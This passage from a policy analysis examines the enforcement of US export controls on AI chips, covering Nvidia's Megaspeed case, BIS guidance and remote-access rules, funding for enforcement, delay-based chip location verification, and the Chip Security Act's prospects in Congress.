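That October, an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that the company's staff had visited Megaspeed that week and "found no evidence of diversion", and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Yet according to McGuire, Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June. Nvidia could have done this as a precaution, without evidence against Megaspeed, but even then its public assurances should have been more careful.

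Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

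In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He did not admit that Nvidia had done anything illegal. Both statements could be true even if smuggling were enormous, because they concern what Nvidia believed about its own customers. Supermicro, for example, buys Nvidia's chips and sells finished servers to other companies. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other suppliers after Nvidia put it on the list.

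Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. That would have been the most useful number from the hearing, but it is still missing. Huang said that Nvidia was creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### Overseas subsidiaries and the May 2026 guidance

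A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese technology company can get AI chips without smuggling if an American seller will supply them openly. The November 2023 licence requirement was supposed to prevent such sales.

The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not say what would happen to the older requirement that the rule had moved.

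A year later, on 31 May, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that BIS had only clarified requirements in place since 2023. FDD interprets the guidance as an admission that BIS had failed to enforce its own controls.

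The bureau's legal argument is reasonable, but its conduct fits poorly with it. The bureau admits that exporters had been asking whether the requirement was still being enforced. It also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice". If a licence was required all along, some of those chips may have been sold illegally, and the bureau has made it easier for the buyers to keep them.

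Nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unclear. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands, which would put this route on the same scale as smuggling. It also cited a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but companies other than Chinese subsidiaries build data centres there too.

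More investigators would have helped identify subsidiaries that hid their Chinese parent companies. Where the parent was obvious, BIS mainly needed to issue a clear statement, which would have cost very little.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Most rentals broke no rule until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

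The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s. BIS adds up the performance of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

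The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or their future supplies may be restricted. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, do not need a licence.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals "contestable", so there may be disputes over whether all those rentals were legal. The law is clearer for future rentals, but enforcing it will be difficult because there is no shipment to intercept when a customer in China logs in remotely. Officials will need to get customer records from data centres abroad and work out who ultimately owns each customer.

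The same rule targets smuggling more directly by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the exporter files reports. Previously, suppliers could ship to Megaspeed as an ordinary Singaporean customer without asking BIS. Now a BIS official would review the sale first and could stop a suspicious order, though the agency's small staff would have more applications to process. The list doesn't include India, one of the countries through which C4ADS traced shipments, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it.

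Kaushik does not seem to have commented publicly on Megaspeed, Huang's testimony or either of the 2026 measures. But one part of the November rule fits his view of the Gulf chip deals in 2025, when he favoured security commitments backed by governments. The Commerce Department says countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tougher licensing, so governments now have a reason not to ignore front companies.

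The new rules still allow sellers to supply Chinese-owned companies inside the United States without a licence. McGuire's example is Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres was a main supplier to Megaspeed even though Inspur is on the Entity List. CBS News found other Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such a company would now need a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia or Singapore, but it could still buy them legally in the United States, and BIS might not hear about them until somebody tried to export them.

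## Would more money and chip tracking stop smuggling, and who supports them?

Kaushik has publicly favoured two diplomatic remedies. In his June 2025 interview about the Gulf chip deals, he used the G42 agreement as his model because a foreign government made security commitments alongside the buyer. At the Hudson Institute that July, he criticised Washington for trading away chip controls. He doesn't seem to have endorsed a budget for BIS or a chip-tracking bill, so the proposals below are other people's.

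More money would probably let BIS catch more smugglers, and tracking would help its agents decide where to look. But someone still has to investigate when tracking flags a chip, and the main tracking bill in Congress would let companies use weaker checks.

### More money for BIS

The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, nearly double its current budget of about $235 million. Congress has so far raised the budget more slowly. The budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

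In 2022 CSIS estimated that BIS could modernise its technology for about $25 million a year over five years, less than an eighth of the proposed increase of $215 million a year. Better software would let analysts connect hundreds of billions of records from government and public sources.

BIS's workload is also growing. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that BIS based its thresholds on the best chips of 2022 and 2023, so a rising share of new chips falls under the controls. Grunewald and Hammond cite forecasts that the number of controlled chips bound for export would more than triple in three years. If so, BIS would have less money per chip even with double the budget. But BIS investigates buyers and shipments, and the number of those may grow more slowly.

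A fee on licence applications could also raise money, but Congress would first have to repeal its ban on such fees. With about 40,000 applications a year, a $2,500 fee would raise $100 million a year. Smugglers would not pay it, because they don't apply for licences.

### Would new agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves in fines, and recent figures seem to support him. BIS enforcement chief David Peters told Congress that the bureau had collected "roughly $278 million" in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, according to New Kerala (2026). That is about one and a half times the bureau's total budget that year and more than twice the $122 million it spent on enforcement.

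But much of the money came from one company, Cadence, which settled with BIS for $95 million and also paid a criminal penalty. Subtracting just the $95 million leaves $183 million for the year, slightly less than the bureau's budget. The $252 million penalty on Applied Materials came in the following fiscal year. The totals depend on one or two such cases a year, which BIS can't count on.

Lutnick may still be right about the arithmetic. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects a new BIS employee to cost about $240,000 a year in pay and benefits (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). At that rate, the Cadence settlement would pay almost 400 people for a year, so a large group of recruits would need to find a similar case only occasionally.

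However, these settlements concerned software and factory equipment, so they are very weak evidence about catching chip smugglers. IAPS argues that a penalty in one of the reported AI chip smuggling cases, several of which involved more than $100 million, could have exceeded the bureau's annual budget. The law allows a penalty that large, since a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, but a shell company that has already passed on the chips and the money can't pay $200 million.

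Judging agents by the fines they bring in could even hurt the effort against smuggling, because an agent who wanted to look productive would audit large American exporters and leave the front companies in Malaysia alone. BIS also doesn't automatically keep the fines it collects. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the government can spend only part of such penalties without a new appropriation, so Congress would still have to provide most of the money for new agents.

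More money would do more good if the law also let agents step in earlier. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls for laws that make sellers vet customers more closely before chips get near a port, because Chinese firms can still buy them inside the United States. He also warns the administration against dropping prosecutions in exchange for trade concessions, a concern similar to Kaushik's complaint about the H20.

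### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Location verification provides evidence of roughly where a chip is. The version that most interests Congress uses signal delay. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the round trip took. Because the number is unpredictable, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

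Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and equipment takes time to respond. A cautious inspector might allow for a radio or laser link, which can carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, and put the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

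Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out a data centre in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the landmark were in Hanoi, the same reply time wouldn't rule out China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away. The system therefore needs landmarks in the right places.

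A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a smuggler can delay it and a congested network can make a chip in Johor look as if it were in Shenzhen. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device near the landmark, or find a flaw in the software.

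A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, but it could also be broken, switched off or still in its box. If 500 chips that one buyer had just installed didn't reply for a month, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip. A chip in Johor would pass even if a Chinese company were renting its computing power.

### Can chipmakers do it?

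Much of the technology for tracking chips exists. According to rebuilding.tech, delay-based verification can use functions already present on advanced chips. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two sources with direct knowledge, that Google tracks its AI chips across its data centres. Google's task is easier than detecting smuggling, because it controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

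By December 2025, Nvidia had built its own technology to verify where chips are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

But Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when asked to confirm his account. Still, the company's own software makes his account plausible. The association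 also represents smaller firms that may find tracking harder, so its objection could be sincere even if Nvidia could comply easily.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version required "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips", according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Supporters have since loosened the bill, and by July 2025 the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed signal-based checks as only one of several acceptable methods.

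Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House bill. In June 2026 he offered a version for the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose a rule and one year to finish it. If Congress passed those terms this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

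Exported AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. This could be signal-based checks, regular on-site audits or regular attestations. Attestations would mostly come from American-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The Commerce Department could require different methods for different regions or companies.

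These options differ greatly. Burnham says the defendants in the Supermicro case created warehouses full of fake products to fool American officials. An auditor who counted boxes might have been deceived, but a dummy server has no secret key and can't sign a challenge. An attestation makes sense for a data centre that an American cloud company runs itself, but much less sense for a newly founded reseller. So the act's effect on smuggling depends heavily on how strict the Commerce Department chooses to be, and the department eased the H200 rules in January.

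Huizenga's text has other limits. It allows the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip, but doesn't require it. The requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips from an American dealer, relabel them and ship them abroad untracked, unless the manufacturer had put the software on every chip it sold. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and other tests were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

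The strongest part of the text may be a provision that gets less attention, which would let BIS record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. Investigators now have to reconstruct it after chips go missing. A good record would help even where tracking failed, because it would show when two companies claimed the same chips.

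The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects BIS to need ten more employees to carry out the act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The CBO doesn't mention staff to visit data centres whose chips stop responding. It also assumes that very few additional people would face penalties, which doesn't fit well with the idea that tracking would expose large-scale smuggling.

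CSIS asks whether technical controls can substitute for "institutional enforcement", and here they can't. A chip that stops responding gives BIS a lead, but BIS still needs an agent who can travel to the site, a government that will let the agent in, and a prosecutor who can show what the seller knew.

### Notifications, whistleblowers and more time

CNAS has proposed and drafted a requirement that sellers notify BIS of AI chip transactions, even those that don't need a licence. BIS could then spot a new company ordering more servers than it could plausibly use. Notifications would add little in the countries covered by the November 2026 licence rule, but more in India, which the rule leaves out.

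The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations, using money from the resulting penalties. According to IAPS, it is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud, and foreigners could claim rewards too. The rewards could reach people whom BIS would struggle to find, such as a warehouse worker in Johor who may know within a day that servers have left. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that informants could include employees of server makers, resellers and foreign data centres.

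But rewards that depend on penalties have the same weakness as Lutnick's argument. An employee who exposes a large server manufacturer might become rich, while one who exposes a shell company with no assets might get nothing and lose their job. A small guaranteed payment for information that leads to a seizure would reduce this problem.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also voted 44–0 to approve a bill that would extend the time limit for bringing export control cases from the usual five years to ten, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The extra time would help an understaffed bureau with a backlog at almost no cost, but it would not get the smuggled chips back.

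### Objections to tracking

False alarms are a practical worry. If a million chips reported once a week and one in a thousand failed to answer for an innocent reason, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a week. The act partly addresses this by giving owners reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. BIS could also group the failures by site and ignore isolated ones, because smugglers usually move whole servers.

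The cost of tracking is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office says the act's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the requirement that firms without licences provide information. The office doesn't count tracking as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to an export licence, so its estimate leaves out the cost of tracking. The June text doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes, which should keep costs down, but someone who physically has the chip may find software easier to tamper with.

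Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms." This overstates the protection, because the text says only that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, which is weaker than prohibiting one. Still, critics who equate measuring a signal's delay with a kill switch are wrong, because the measurement doesn't require any ability to shut a chip down.

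Foreign buyers may be suspicious anyway. The Standard reports that China's cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask about backdoors after Americans began proposing location checks. Nvidia strongly denied having any. If buyers in other countries reacted the same way, the company could lose honest customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues instead that Washington will allow chips to be sold more freely abroad when it is confident that they will stay with their intended buyers. Huizenga's text calls for the department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms but doesn't guarantee them.

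Many in the industry would rather Congress fund BIS than create new duties for sellers. BIS does need investigators, because alerts about smuggled chips are useless if no one investigates them. But a larger staff would still have to find out where the chips are, and chipmakers can do that far more cheaply than inspectors can.

A deeper objection is that chip controls will fail or backfire even if BIS enforces them well, because they encourage China to build its own chips and cost American companies the revenue they need to stay ahead. In *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, Mollenkamp (2026) reports that Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, described Huang as "one of the strongest proponents for not having export controls". If this objection is right, better enforcement would make things worse. The profits from smuggling suggest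 that Chinese buyers still badly want American chips, but don't show how long that demand will last. Beijing is already pushing its firms to use domestic components, and may continue whatever BIS does.

None of these critics seems to have been responding to Kaushik, and published replies that name him are very hard to find. He answered David Sacks and Scott Bessent in the dispute over the H20, but there is no sign that they replied.

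### Support in Congress

Tracking has broad support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to approve the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) had urged members to vote for it. The committee has also advanced whistleblower protections, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

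In July, senior senators included the act in a package of changes to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year, often with unrelated measures attached. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says the package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a role in decisions on chip exports to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act addresses the problem Kaushik raised at Hudson, but it would use pressure on allies, while he emphasised American credibility.

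The same account reports that all three face significant opposition from the technology industry. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also found that chip companies disliked the tracking proposal. Outside the industry, Tiahrt (2026) argued in November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, that Congress should keep such provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming American chipmakers.

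By then, allegations that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had strengthened the bill's supporters. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the allegations made the chip measures more likely to pass. The allegations made opposing tracking more awkward, though they aren't evidence that it works.

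On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his committee oversees export controls. At Huang's hearing the same day, Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The question was awkward for the bill, which would accept attestations from some of those companies.

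The Chip Security Act was still a proposal at the start of December. Its chances depend partly on disputes unrelated to chips. In July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its price and the war with Iran. If it passes, Congress will still have to appropriate money for the ten new employees.
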